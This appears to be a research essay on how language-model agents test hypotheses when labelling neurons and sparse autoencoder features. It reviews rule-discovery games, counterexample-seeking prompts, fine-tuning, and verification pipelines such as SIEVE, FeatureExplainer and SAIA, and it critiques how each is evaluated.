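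Here $b$ is the share of positive tests, $e$ is 1 if the annotator found an error in that game's answers and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is an adjustment for each model. For a typical model ($u=0$) in a game with no detected error, the predicted chance of winning is 71% if a quarter of its tests are positive and 24% if three quarters are. The 95% interval for the error coefficient runs from −0.411 to 0.165, so the data are consistent with errors having no effect.

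That makes bad answers an unlikely main cause, though it doesn't rule them out. The annotator saw at most two answers per game and would have missed errors in the rest, and this kind of noise tends to shrink an estimated effect. The regression also doesn't control for how hard each game was. Games with the target "artifact" were the hardest, with most models winning 0% to 30% of them, and they also had the highest share of positive tests, so some of the link between positive tests and losing may reflect hard categories.

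A second experiment gives another reason to think that negative tests are only part of the explanation. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models look for hidden rules about number triples, as in Wason's task. They too found that models that ran more negative tests succeeded more often. But when they switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its negative tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14 per positive test. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way. Reasoning evidently helped these models in some other way, perhaps by letting them draw better conclusions from the answers they got.

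### How the hypotheses went wrong

Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini compare the player's hypothesis with the target at every test. For every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, the hypothesis was a strict subset of the target more than half the time.

They then counted how often a test refuted the current hypothesis. The rate ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and its correlation with the share of positive tests was −0.937. Most of this correlation follows from the design of the games. If hypotheses are usually too narrow, a player that runs mainly positive tests will seldom refute them.

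Many of the lost games went wrong in a different way. In lost games, the model's hypothesis more often covered only some of the target category's members and also included things outside it. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a hypothesis was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones.

One of its lost games shows how this happens. The target was "artifact", and the opening items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. Negative tests quickly ruled out "devices with coils", because resistors conformed, and "electrical components", because gears did. The player then guessed too broadly, with "tangible physical objects", and spent the rest of the game looking for something in between. It came close on turn 11 with "man-made components of engineered systems", and by turn 14 "man-made objects" would have fitted every answer it had received. But it also tried syllable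 counts, and on turn 13 it guessed that the items all contained the letter "o", citing "chair", "car" and "computer", though only "computer" does. Nine of its 14 tests were negative, so its problem was in interpreting the results.

Hypotheses about spelling or sound were common in the games that strong models lost. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one in 92% of its lost games and GLM-5 in 98%. These figures probably overstate how much such hypotheses matter. A lost game lasts all 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's wins took 5.6 on average, so a lost game offers many more chances to propose one. A model may also turn to spelling because its better hypotheses have already failed.

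The stronger models sometimes failed because they reached the right hypothesis but kept testing instead of guessing it, then dropped it or ran out of turns. A rule that simply forces an agent to keep testing could make this failure more common.

### Neurons don't reject labels

The most important difference between the games and neuron labelling is probably the feedback on guesses. A neuron responds to inputs but gives no feedback on a label. Researchers can't easily provide that feedback either. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features a sparse autoencoder finds come with no correct explanation to check a label against.

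Some models in FalsifyBench relied heavily on being told their guesses were wrong. Llama-4-Maverick averaged 3.8 guesses in the games it won, nearly three of them wrong. It would have lost many of those games if its first guess had been final. GPT-5.2-Chat and the two GPT-OSS models averaged fewer than two guesses per win, so they would have lost fewer. Without this feedback, every model's success rate would probably fall, most of all for models that were worse at testing their hypotheses.

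Players in Jhaveri and colleagues' game don't get this help. They state a guess before each test but never learn whether it is right. Without special prompting, the share of positive tests ranged from about 58% to 88% across the eleven models. GPT-OSS-20B's share in FalsifyBench was far lower, at 24%, but the missing feedback may not be the reason, because the models, the rules and the way of classifying tests all differ too. Unlike an agent labelling neurons, a player can't stop early. The game lasts 45 turns, and a correct guess at any point counts as success.

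Eleusis, a card game in which players experiment to find a hidden rule, is a closer comparison for the decision to stop. In Hugging Face's *Can LLMs play the game of science*, the model decides when to commit to a guess, and a wrong guess loses as many points as two extra turns. Hugging Face found that overconfidence lowered the scores of all 12 models it tested. An interpretability agent faces no such penalty and usually isn't told when it is wrong, so it has even less reason to wait.

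### Graded activations can help or mislead

A neuron's output is more informative than the game's answers. In *FIND*, for example, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built synthetic neurons, each with a known concept. A language model scores from 0 to 1 how strongly a word is associated with that concept. The agent picks the words and decides when to stop, and it gets no correction if its label is wrong.

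In one run, the concept was "road transport" and the agent was GPT-4. It started with a few random words, of which only "car" scored high. Further rounds gave 0.98 for "bus", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat". The middling scores show roughly where the edge of the concept lies. In FalsifyBench, the player would have learned only that some triple containing "boat" did not conform, not which item made it fail. In this respect, an agent should be less likely to label neurons too narrowly.

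But the agent has to test the right words. After testing 25 words, GPT-4 described the neuron as selective for ground transportation vehicles. Every high-scoring word was a vehicle, but GPT-4 had never tested "highway" or "traffic light", so its tests couldn't show whether the neuron responded to road transport more generally.

A strict cut-off that turns graded activations into a yes or no can also hide evidence against a narrow label. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), which checks labels for neurons in an image classifier, counts an image as activating a neuron only if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum. An image that sets a new maximum can therefore remove evidence against the label it supports, as it can under MAIA's rule about updating. If the invented neuron's highest activation rises from 10 to 12,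 the cut-off rises from 8 to 9.6, and an image of a wall clock that scores 9 no longer counts as activating the neuron.

### Rare activations and varied exemplars

Negative tests are less productive on neurons than in the games. The targets in FalsifyBench are very broad, so a player that tests something outside its hypothesis has a fair chance of finding an example that fits the target. Kim and colleagues say that typically under 1% of a sparse autoencoder's features are active on any one input. An average feature is therefore inactive on more than 99% of inputs, and a carelessly chosen negative test will nearly always find no activation. That result is consistent with a narrow label, so an agent could run a dozen such tests and become more confident in the label each time.

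The starting examples probably help the agent. FalsifyBench deliberately draws all three of its examples from one subcategory, whereas a neuron's exemplars come from a whole dataset and may show its range. In tests by Schwettmann and colleagues, GPT-4 successfully described 56% of the synthetic concept neurons when it had to find active words by itself. With ten example words, two related to the concept and eight unrelated, it reached 89%, whether or not it could also run experiments. Narrow labels could still score well, though, because an evaluator only had to use the description to pick the right word from three, and the two wrong words came from other concepts. The label "dogs" might well pass for a neuron that responds to all animals.

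Real neurons may also not match any simple category. In the games, a player whose guess of "vertebrate" proves too narrow can move up to "animal". Kim and colleagues describe features that seem to follow a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, because another feature activates in those cases. Moving to a broader category would not give the right label for such a feature. Models did poorly on "artifact", whose members have little in common, which suggests that they would struggle with these features too. They might well stop at whichever part of the pattern has a familiar name.

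Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games to reward negative tests, so an agent that labels neurons shouldn't aim to match GPT-5.2-Chat, for which 27% of tests were positive. In the road transport run, GPT-4 used a positive test, "boat", to correct its early hypothesis, "transportation-related objects", which was too broad.

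## Prompts that ask for counterexamples

Language models tend to test examples that fit their own guesses, and the easiest remedy is to ask them to try examples that don't. Psychologists developed instructions of this kind for people attempting Wason's task, and Jhaveri and colleagues tried two of them on language models in their number game. Both helped models that reasoned before answering, but one hurt the performance of models that answered immediately. The game involves no neurons, so the results only suggest how an interpretability agent might respond.

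### Counting tests inside and outside the guess

Each game starts from a triple that fits four different rules. The triple (−9, 55, −71), for example, contains only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of 3. The researchers ran a separate game with each of the four as the hidden rule, so 20 starting triples gave 80 test games for each model and prompt. They tested eight models but count them as eleven, because three sizes of Qwen3 played both with and without their reasoning mode, called thinking mode.

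A second model translates the guess stated before each test into a short Python function, which shows whether the guess predicts a "yes" for the tested triple. If it does, the test is compatible with the guess (a positive test), and if not, it is incompatible (a negative test). The researchers then compute

$$\text{I:C}=\frac{\text{number of incompatible tests}}{\text{number of compatible tests}}$$

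over all games, counting tests only up to the first correct guess. When one of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand, 197 were right.

A ratio of $r$ means that a share $1/(1+r)$ of the tests were positive, so a ratio of 1 means equal numbers of both kinds. In Wason's study, the ratio was 1.79 (36% positive tests) for students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 (81%) for those whose first announcement was wrong. Within the second group, it was 0.50 for students who were right at the second attempt and 0.19 for those who were wrong again. Without special prompting, the language models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, all well below the 1.79 of the students who were right the first time.

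Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that positive tests can expose a guess that is too broad, but they defend the measure by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some of the test rules are narrow, though, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". A player who guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all end with 1" can find the error with a positive test such as 3, 5, 7.

### The two instructions

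The researchers illustrate the prompts with a game that starts from 12, −36, −36 and has the hidden rule "all even". Under the plain instructions, the sample player guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a "yes" both times, and keeps its guess.

The first instruction, Think-in-Opposites, adds a procedure for choosing each test:

1. Look at the example and pick one property it has.
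2. Make up a triple that has the opposite property.
3. Test whether the new triple still fits the hidden rule.
4. If it does, the property is probably irrelevant. If it doesn't, the property may be crucial.

Here the property is that the last two numbers are equal. The triple 2, 4, 6 has the opposite property and also fits the hidden rule, so the guess must be wrong.

Dual-Goal changes the task itself, using the two groups from the earlier variant of Wason's task, DAX for triples that fit the hidden rule and MED for those that don't. The player must state a rule for each group before every test, and the answer to a test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". In the sample game, the player's MED rule is that the second and third numbers are not equal. It tests 2, 4, 6, which fits that rule, but the answer is "DAX", so both of its rules are wrong and it moves to "all even".

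### Who benefited

The table gives each model's success rate, with its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests in brackets.

| Model | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
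| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| **Without thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

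Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six models in thinking mode. Across all eleven rows, success averaged about 32% with the plain instructions and 39% with the two prompts.

In thinking mode, every model did better with either prompt. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points on average and Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6, but neither significantly changed the ratio.

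Dual-Goal can fail badly. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B's success fell from 33% to 10%, and under Dual-Goal it won only games where its first guess, made before any test, was already right. In the other games, it never found the rule in 45 tests. Models without thinking had to reply in a fixed format with no working, so they had no room to compare two rules with the evidence so far. Interpretability agents usually write out their reasoning, so the upper half of the table is probably the better guide to them. These models are also fairly old, and the strongest, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gained the least.

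### More negative tests did not always mean more success

Thinking mode raised the Qwen3 models' success but lowered their ratio, and the prompts sometimes changed one without the other. Under Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rose by 9 points while its ratio barely changed. Perhaps choosing one property at a time made the answers easier to interpret, even when the tests were no more likely to fall outside the guess.

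The researchers also ran a shorter version of the game, limited to four tests and five guesses. They gave three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of candidate rules and told them that the rules were all equally likely.

| Model, given a list of candidates | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% (0.55) | 78% (0.92) |
| Qwen3-14B | 79% (0.87) | 79% (1.91) |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% (1.00) | 79% (2.05) |

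For the two larger models, Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio but hardly changed the success rate. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest the task had become too simple for how a model explores to matter much. But even under the plain instructions, the ratios were several times higher than in the main game. Seeing the alternatives may have been enough to make the models test cases outside their favourite guess. An agent labelling a neuron could write its own list of alternatives, but the right label might not be on it.

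The benefit also depended on the kind of rule. These are average success rates for the six models in thinking mode, calculated from the researchers' results for each model:

| Kind of rule | Games per model | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, e.g. "all negative" | 15 | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Parity, e.g. "exactly two odd" | 15 | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Ordering, e.g. "descending" | 25 | 31% | 46% | 45% |
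| Number properties, e.g. "all prime" | 25 | 65% | 71% | 57% |

Sign rules made up less than a fifth of the games but accounted for about 70% of Dual-Goal's net gain. All six models had also run the fewest negative tests per positive test on these rules. Having to describe the MED triples may have prompted the models to try changing the signs, which they had rarely done before. Dual-Goal lowered the average on number properties, where the models already did well. Think-in-Opposites had smaller but more even effects, which makes it the safer choice for a task as different as labelling neurons.

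### Training the habit into a model

A prompt has to be included in every run, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour into the Qwen3 models. They recorded the tests and reasoning that a model produced in thinking mode under Think-in-Opposites, then fine-tuned a model to produce them under the plain instructions. The training data came from 1,600 games with different rules from the test games, including games the model had lost.

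Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own recorded tests raised its score from 41% to 64%, slightly above the 61% it reached with the prompt. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% when fine-tuned on its own tests, but the gain fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). It reached 59% when fine-tuned on Qwen3-32B's tests, and 44% when the larger model had played without the special prompt, so part of its gain came from copying a stronger player.

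To see whether the habit carried over to other tasks, the researchers used the Blicket test from developmental psychology. Some objects, the "blickets", turn on a machine when placed on it. The player must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs any of them, all of them, or exactly one. After fine-tuning on the number game, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these games, up from 57%. The original model did better still, solving 86%, when given a version of Think-in-Opposites written for the task. Qwen3-8B's improvement, from 32% to 34%, could easily be chance.

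The mathematics results showed the opposite pattern. The researchers gave the models two sets of competition problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and let them retry up to five times. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B eventually solved from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on Beyond AIME. Both gains were significant. Qwen3-32B's gains were smaller and not significant, possibly because it had less room to improve.

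Neither model improved significantly on both new tasks. The mathematics test is a poor match for neuron labelling, because an agent labelling neurons isn't told when its label is wrong. The Blicket test is closer, since it gives no feedback on guesses either, and there a prompt written for the task worked better than training on a different task.

### The same instructions for a neuron

What follows is an illustration using the invented round-object neuron, and nobody has tested these instructions on real neurons as part of the research described here. Suppose the agent's best image so far shows a red ball underwater. Think-in-Opposites might become:

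> Take the last image that activated the neuron. Name one property of the image and change it to its opposite, leaving everything else alone. If the neuron still activates, drop that property from the label. If it doesn't, test the property again in a different image.

The agent replaces the water with a lawn and measures an activation of 10, so it drops "underwater". It turns the ball blue and measures 9, so it drops "red". A blue cube gives only 1, which means something about the ball matters. A blue plate gives 9, so the neuron responds to round objects, not just balls. These activations are all below the record of 12, so the agent would have to ignore MAIA's rule about updating only when activations rise.

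Editing images that activate a neuron suits the search for counterexamples to a narrow label. A random image from outside the label seldom activates the neuron, but an edited version of an activating image is much more likely to, because most of its content stays the same.

The procedure can still miss properties, because the agent can only change the ones it notices, and the opposite of a ball is less obvious than the opposite of an odd number. It can also miss part of what a polysemantic neuron responds to. If the neuron responded to anything red as well as anything round, the blue ball would still activate it and the blue cube would not. The agent would conclude that only roundness mattered, and its label would leave out red objects that weren't round. To find those, it would need to repeat the procedure from several different exemplars.

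Dual-Goal might become:

> Keep two labels, DAX for images that activate the neuron and MED for images that don't. Record each result as DAX or MED, then revise both labels.

The agent's first MED label would probably be "anything except a red ball underwater". A wall clock fits that label but activates the neuron, so the result is DAX and the agent has to revise both labels. Testing an empty wall would still be uninformative.

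Such wasted tests would be far more common with neurons than in the number game. A rule like "mixed signs" covers about three quarters of all the triples a player could choose, so even a carelessly chosen triple has a good chance of exposing an error in the MED label. An agent using Dual-Goal on neurons would do better to choose MED images that resemble known exemplars. It might also struggle to write a useful MED label. Jhaveri and colleagues left Dual-Goal out of the Blicket test because hypotheses in that task have no well-defined opposite.

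### Asking for a simple label or a specific one

Other prompts tell the model how general its label should be, without changing how it tests the label. An instruction to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence (Occam's razor) would favour "ball" over "red ball underwater" if both fitted the exemplars. An instruction to be specific, like the one in MAIA's prompt, would favour the longer label.

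To test whether an Occam's razor instruction helps, researchers would have to label the same features with and without it. One suitable setting is *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) labelled features of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) using the abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. GPT-4o wrote each label from the five abstracts that activated the feature most and some random abstracts that didn't activate it. GPT-4o-mini then used the label to predict whether the feature would activate on three random activating abstracts and three non-activating ones.

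The median correlation between prediction and activation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. These figures compare features from autoencoders of different sizes, so they don't measure the effect of any one instruction in the prompt.

An improvement on this score would also be hard to interpret, because labels that are too broad lower it much less than labels that are too narrow. In one of the autoencoders, 16 of 3,072 features are active on each abstract, so an average feature is active on about 0.5% of abstracts. If a label covered all of those and as many again that don't activate the feature, three random non-activating abstracts would all fall outside the label about 98% of the time, and the error would go unnoticed. A label that covered only half of the activating abstracts would fit all three activating examples one time in eight. If an Occam's razor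 instruction made labels broader, the score would rise where this fixed narrow labels and barely fall where it made others too broad.

O'Neill and colleagues also found groups of features in which a broad "parent" tends to be active alongside several narrower "children". A single instruction about how general labels should be can't suit both, because a label that fits a child is too narrow for its parent.

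The evidence on "be specific" is no better. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) examined how a language model's features change when it learns to handle images. For each feature, they showed GPT-4o-mini up to five of the top samples, each an image with its text, and asked for one short sentence. They told it to rely on consistent patterns and to "be specific; no hedging". They then had a model use the sentence to sort held-out samples that activated the feature from random ones that were meant not to, and computed an F1 score.

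They compared two versions of this procedure. One added heatmaps showing which parts of each image the most relevant attention heads focused on, and in early results this typically raised F1 by about 0.2. The gain shows that heatmaps help, but both versions told the model to be specific, so the effect of that instruction is unknown. If the held-out samples also came from the top of the activation range, a label that was too narrow could still score well, because those samples would probably share the same incidental details.

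The published labels, such as "facing direction relations" (F1 of 0.8), don't look overloaded with detail, and the request to rely on consistent patterns may have helped. But the "no hedging" instruction could do harm. A model that has seen five balls can't write "balls, and possibly other round objects", which would have warned readers that nobody had checked how far the label extends.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt and scoring in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. The same seven researchers wrote both papers, so this isn't independent support for the prompt's wording. They treat the labels as a "qualitative validation layer" and rely mainly on removing features from the model to see which abilities get worse. Removing one feature, for example, cut accuracy on questions about "above" by 15.5 percentage points and had little effect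 on general questions or non-spatial relations. That is good evidence that the feature matters for "above". But they tested each spatial feature on the relation it seemed to encode most strongly, so a feature that mattered just as much for "below" could still have a label that mentions only "above".

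## Systems that test a label before accepting it

An agent prompted to look for counterexamples still decides for itself when to stop looking. Four recent systems instead run a fixed test on each proposed label before making it final. Whether such a test catches a label that is too narrow depends mostly on which inputs it includes that the label doesn't cover.

### Near misses and unrelated inputs

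An input that doesn't fit the label can be a near miss, which shares most of its content with inputs that do fit, or it can be unrelated. For the label "red ball underwater", a red ball on a lawn is a near miss and an empty car park is unrelated. A near miss is far more likely to activate the neuron, which would show that the label is too narrow.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a check on labels for the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. GPT-4o receives a label with ten top exemplars and 15 random samples, and marks the ones that match. The random samples can reveal a label that is far too broad, but they are less likely to reveal one that is too narrow if the feature is rarely active. For a feature active on one input in 200, the chance that at least one of 15 random inputs activates it is $1-0.995^{15}$, or about 7%, so a narrow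 label would pass all 15 tests at least 93% of the time. Evidence that the label is too narrow would usually have to come from the ten top exemplars, which may all share the same incidental detail.

Near misses also have to differ from the label in the right property. A red cube underwater is a near miss, but it wouldn't activate the invented round-object neuron, so an agent that tried only cubes would keep its narrow label.

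### Testing a label only on images that fit it

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a pipeline that labels neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. The pipeline follows a fixed sequence of steps, and no agent chooses the experiments.

SIEVE first drops neurons that have no clear preference. It measures the activation $a_i(x)$ of neuron $i$ on every image in a dataset and keeps the neuron only if

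$$\frac{\text{99th percentile of } a_i}{\text{median of } a_i}>\beta,$$

with $\beta$ set to 10. It then takes the 20 images with the highest activations, crops each to the region where the neuron responds most, and groups the crops by visual similarity. A neuron that responds to two different things should produce two groups.

Each group gets its own candidate labels from a fixed list of concepts. SIEVE compares crops and concepts using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. The score of concept $t$ for group $C$ is the average similarity $s$ between the concept and the crops:

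$$g(t,C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}s(x,t)$$

The two concepts with the highest scores become hypotheses. To verify one, SIEVE has an image generator draw a set of pictures $D$ from the concept alone, and computes the activation rate:

$$\text{AR}=\frac{\text{images in } D \text{ with activation above } T_i}{\text{images in } D}$$

The threshold $T_i$ is the level that only 1% of the dataset's images exceed. Ji and colleagues average the activation rate over all hypotheses and discard every hypothesis below that average. For one neuron in the classifier ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and a hypothesis about small round beards had a rate of only 0.26, although both came from images that activated the neuron strongly. SIEVE discards failed hypotheses but doesn't use the failures to write better ones.

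This verification can't detect a label that is too narrow, because every test image is meant to fit the label. The activation rate is a form of precision, and its strict threshold can favour the narrower of two labels. For the invented neuron, only ten of the 1,000 images can exceed the top-1% threshold, so at most ten of the 120 images that fit "round objects" count as active, a rate of 8%. The four images of red balls underwater could all be among those ten, which would give a rate of 100%. Generated images usually show their subject more clearly than photographs do, so the real gap would be smaller, but the narrower label would still score higher.

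The earlier steps offer better protection. Cropping removes much of the background, which may include the water. Grouping allows several labels for one neuron, and a fixed list of concepts is unlikely to contain anything as specific as "red ball underwater".

The main results for ResNet-50, a larger classifier, are below. The last column gives the similarity between the label and the class name for neurons in the final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class.

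| Method | Mean activation rate | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| WWW | 50.2% | 0.771 |
| DnD | 51.5% | 0.760 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 0.787 |
| SIEVE without verification | 72.9% | 0.766 |
| SIEVE | 86.3% | 0.791 |

Ji and colleagues emphasise that SIEVE's labels activate their neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. Part of that lead arises because they discard hypotheses with below-average activation rates before computing the average, which necessarily raises it. The two methods' labels are almost equally similar to the correct names. Verification did raise SIEVE's similarity score from 0.766 to 0.791, which suggests that it removes some wrong labels.

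The test also depends on the image generator. For a classifier trained on satellite images, which the generator draws poorly, the mean activation rate fell to 75.5%.

### Rival labels and matched controls

FeatureExplainer tests inputs on both sides of the label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built it as the labelling half of the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, and it works on language models:

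1. It starts from one or more labels, which can come from a user, an existing database or the feature's top exemplars.
2. For each label, a language model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. The system measures the feature's activation on all of them.
3. It scores each label on seven metrics and ranks the labels by their average position.
4. The language model looks at the weakest metrics, writes revised labels, and returns to step 2.

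Two of the metrics measure how much higher activations are on the activating texts than on the controls. A third, detection F1, measures how well a language model using only the label can pick out five activating examples mixed with five others. The remaining four measure whether the label identifies the right words and how well it matches the examples in meaning.

Many of the controls are probably near misses, since the researchers describe them as matched and the agent's prompt calls for edge and adversarial cases. A narrow label can lose points because a control that activates the feature would reduce the gap between the two sets of activations. It can also lower detection F1 because it doesn't fit some of the activating examples.

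The system may then draw the wrong conclusion from the low score. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando treat poor detection as a sign that the label is too broad, but a label that is too narrow can produce the same low score. An agent that responded by adding another condition would make the narrow label worse.

The stopping rule has the same bias. The loop ends when the same label has ranked first in consecutive iterations, its average rank has improved by less than 0.5, and new controls have revealed no further counterexamples. The researchers measure the last condition by whether false positives increase. A false positive is an input that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, so it shows that the label is too broad. A control that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label is a false negative. It would show that the label is too narrow, but the rule as they define it doesn't count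 false negatives.

The agent's prompt gives a simpler rule, to stop at 80% test accuracy and 85% confidence, or after three iterations by default. With 24 tests, a label can still meet the 80% threshold with four wrong predictions. All four errors could be controls that activated the feature, which would be a third of the controls.

### Did refinement improve the labels?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the gain from each iteration by generating a label in one pass, revising it up to four times in the loop, and recording which version ranked highest on the seven metrics. The table shows how often each version came first.

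| Model writing the labels | Layer | Features | One-pass label | 1st revision | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
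| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The paper concludes that refinement consistently beats the one-pass label, because a revised label won for about 80% of features with the two stronger models, Gemini and Claude. But each feature had up to four revised labels and only one original, so if all five were always present, a random ranking would also put a revised label first 80% of the time. Gemini's results match that rate almost exactly, and Claude's are close. With GPT-4o mini, the original won far more often than chance would predict.

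Some runs may have stopped early and produced fewer revisions, in which case the revised labels did slightly better than this comparison suggests. The win rates also don't measure how much better the winning label was. To show a gain, the researchers would need to compare the final label with the original on examples that weren't used to choose it.

In one case study, a feature began with the label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". This label seriously omitted that the texts were in informal French. The loop corrected the omission, and the winning label, "informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts", raised detection F1 from 0.89 to 1.00. All four revisions still kept the original label's reference to technology, which makes the new label too narrow if the feature responds to informal French on any subject.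 A chatty French text about cooking would test this, but the published scores don't show how the feature responds to one.

This fits the researchers' account, in which the loop mainly adds missing conditions and corrects labels that are too broad. But the ranking sometimes rejects excess detail. For another feature, the revisions grew into descriptions such as "pharmacology and geometry terms with complex noun phrases and Spanish morphology", and all of them ranked below the two starting labels, one of which was "coding snippets and equations". Because quite different labels had similar support, the agent reported the feature as polysemantic, which is safer than choosing a label that covers only part of what the feature responds to.

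### Results on actual neurons

Most of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoder features, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tested ordinary neurons in a weight-sparse transformer, a language model trained so that most of its connection weights are zero. This tends to make each neuron easier to interpret. The model had 12 layers and was trained on Python code.

The other half of their system, FeatureFinder, searched for neurons that responded differently to 16 kinds of code, such as import statements and comments. FeatureExplainer then labelled the top neuron for 14 of these kinds and tested each label on new prompts. The predictions were 75% accurate on average, and more than 50% accurate for 12 of the 14 neurons. Accuracy was 100% for a neuron that responded to error-handling code, 94% for one that responded to imports, and 69% for one that responded to class definitions.

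These are useful results on real neurons, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a label is too narrow or too broad. A label would score 75% if all of its predicted positives and half of its controls activated the neuron, in which case it would be far too narrow. It would get the same score if only half of its predicted positives and none of its controls activated the neuron, but then it would be too broad.

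FeatureFinder's search has a related weakness. It looks for neurons that distinguish one category from another, so it can exclude a broad neuron before anyone tries to label it. Researchers studying the model by hand had identified four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. FeatureFinder found two of them, one for double quotes and one for single quotes, but missed a neuron because it responded to both.

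Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the loop doesn't guarantee steady improvement. They also say that language models write less informative tests for features that are abstract or depend on context. Good near misses are hardest to invent for these features. For example, it is easy to change "can't" to "won't", but much less clear what the nearest alternative to a sarcastic remark would be.

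### An agent that checks its own conclusion

SAIA, an agent that Li and colleagues adapted from MAIA, comes closest to having the check that MAIA lacked in the underwater case. It tries to find which visual attributes raise an image classifier's score for an object, for example whether a vase scores higher when it holds flowers. SAIA studies the classifier's output rather than a hidden neuron, but the same test could apply to both.

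SAIA runs experiments until it reaches a conclusion. A separate language model then receives the conclusion and writes 20 image prompts, ten for the object with the attribute and ten for the same object without it. An image generator produces the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA gets back all the images and scores, along with ten real images that scored highly, and starts a new round of experiments. Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four.

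The ten pictures without the attribute deliberately keep the object and vary the rest of the scene. For the label "balls underwater", they would show balls on dry land. If those activated the neuron as strongly as the underwater pictures, the label would fail.

The label might pass, though, if water slightly increased the activation. In the earlier example, dry round objects averaged 10 and wet ones 13, and anything above 5 counted as active. A test that compares averages might accept the label because of that gap of 3. That would be reasonable for SAIA, which looks for attributes that change the score. A test for neuron labels should count how many of the dry images are active. Nearly all of them would be, which would show that the label is too narrow.

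To evaluate SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known dependencies of 18 types. Each combines an object detector with an attribute detector. One of them recognises birds, for example, but lowers its score unless the bird is on a beach. There is a strong and a weak version of the effect. The researchers compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- a one-pass description of the top exemplars,
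- an agent like MAIA with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no self-check, and
- the best conclusion from ten independent runs of that agent.

The evaluation measured how well each conclusion predicted whether new images would score high or low. SAIA's accuracy generally rose from round to round and ended above that of all three alternatives, so repeated attempts alone don't explain its advantage. However, the comparison favors SAIA because this measure is nearly the same as the self-check it uses to decide when to stop.

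In a second, more independent comparison, GPT-4 received the true dependency and two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and chose the closer match. With the strong effect, it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Self-checking helped on both measures, but the improvement on this one was modest.

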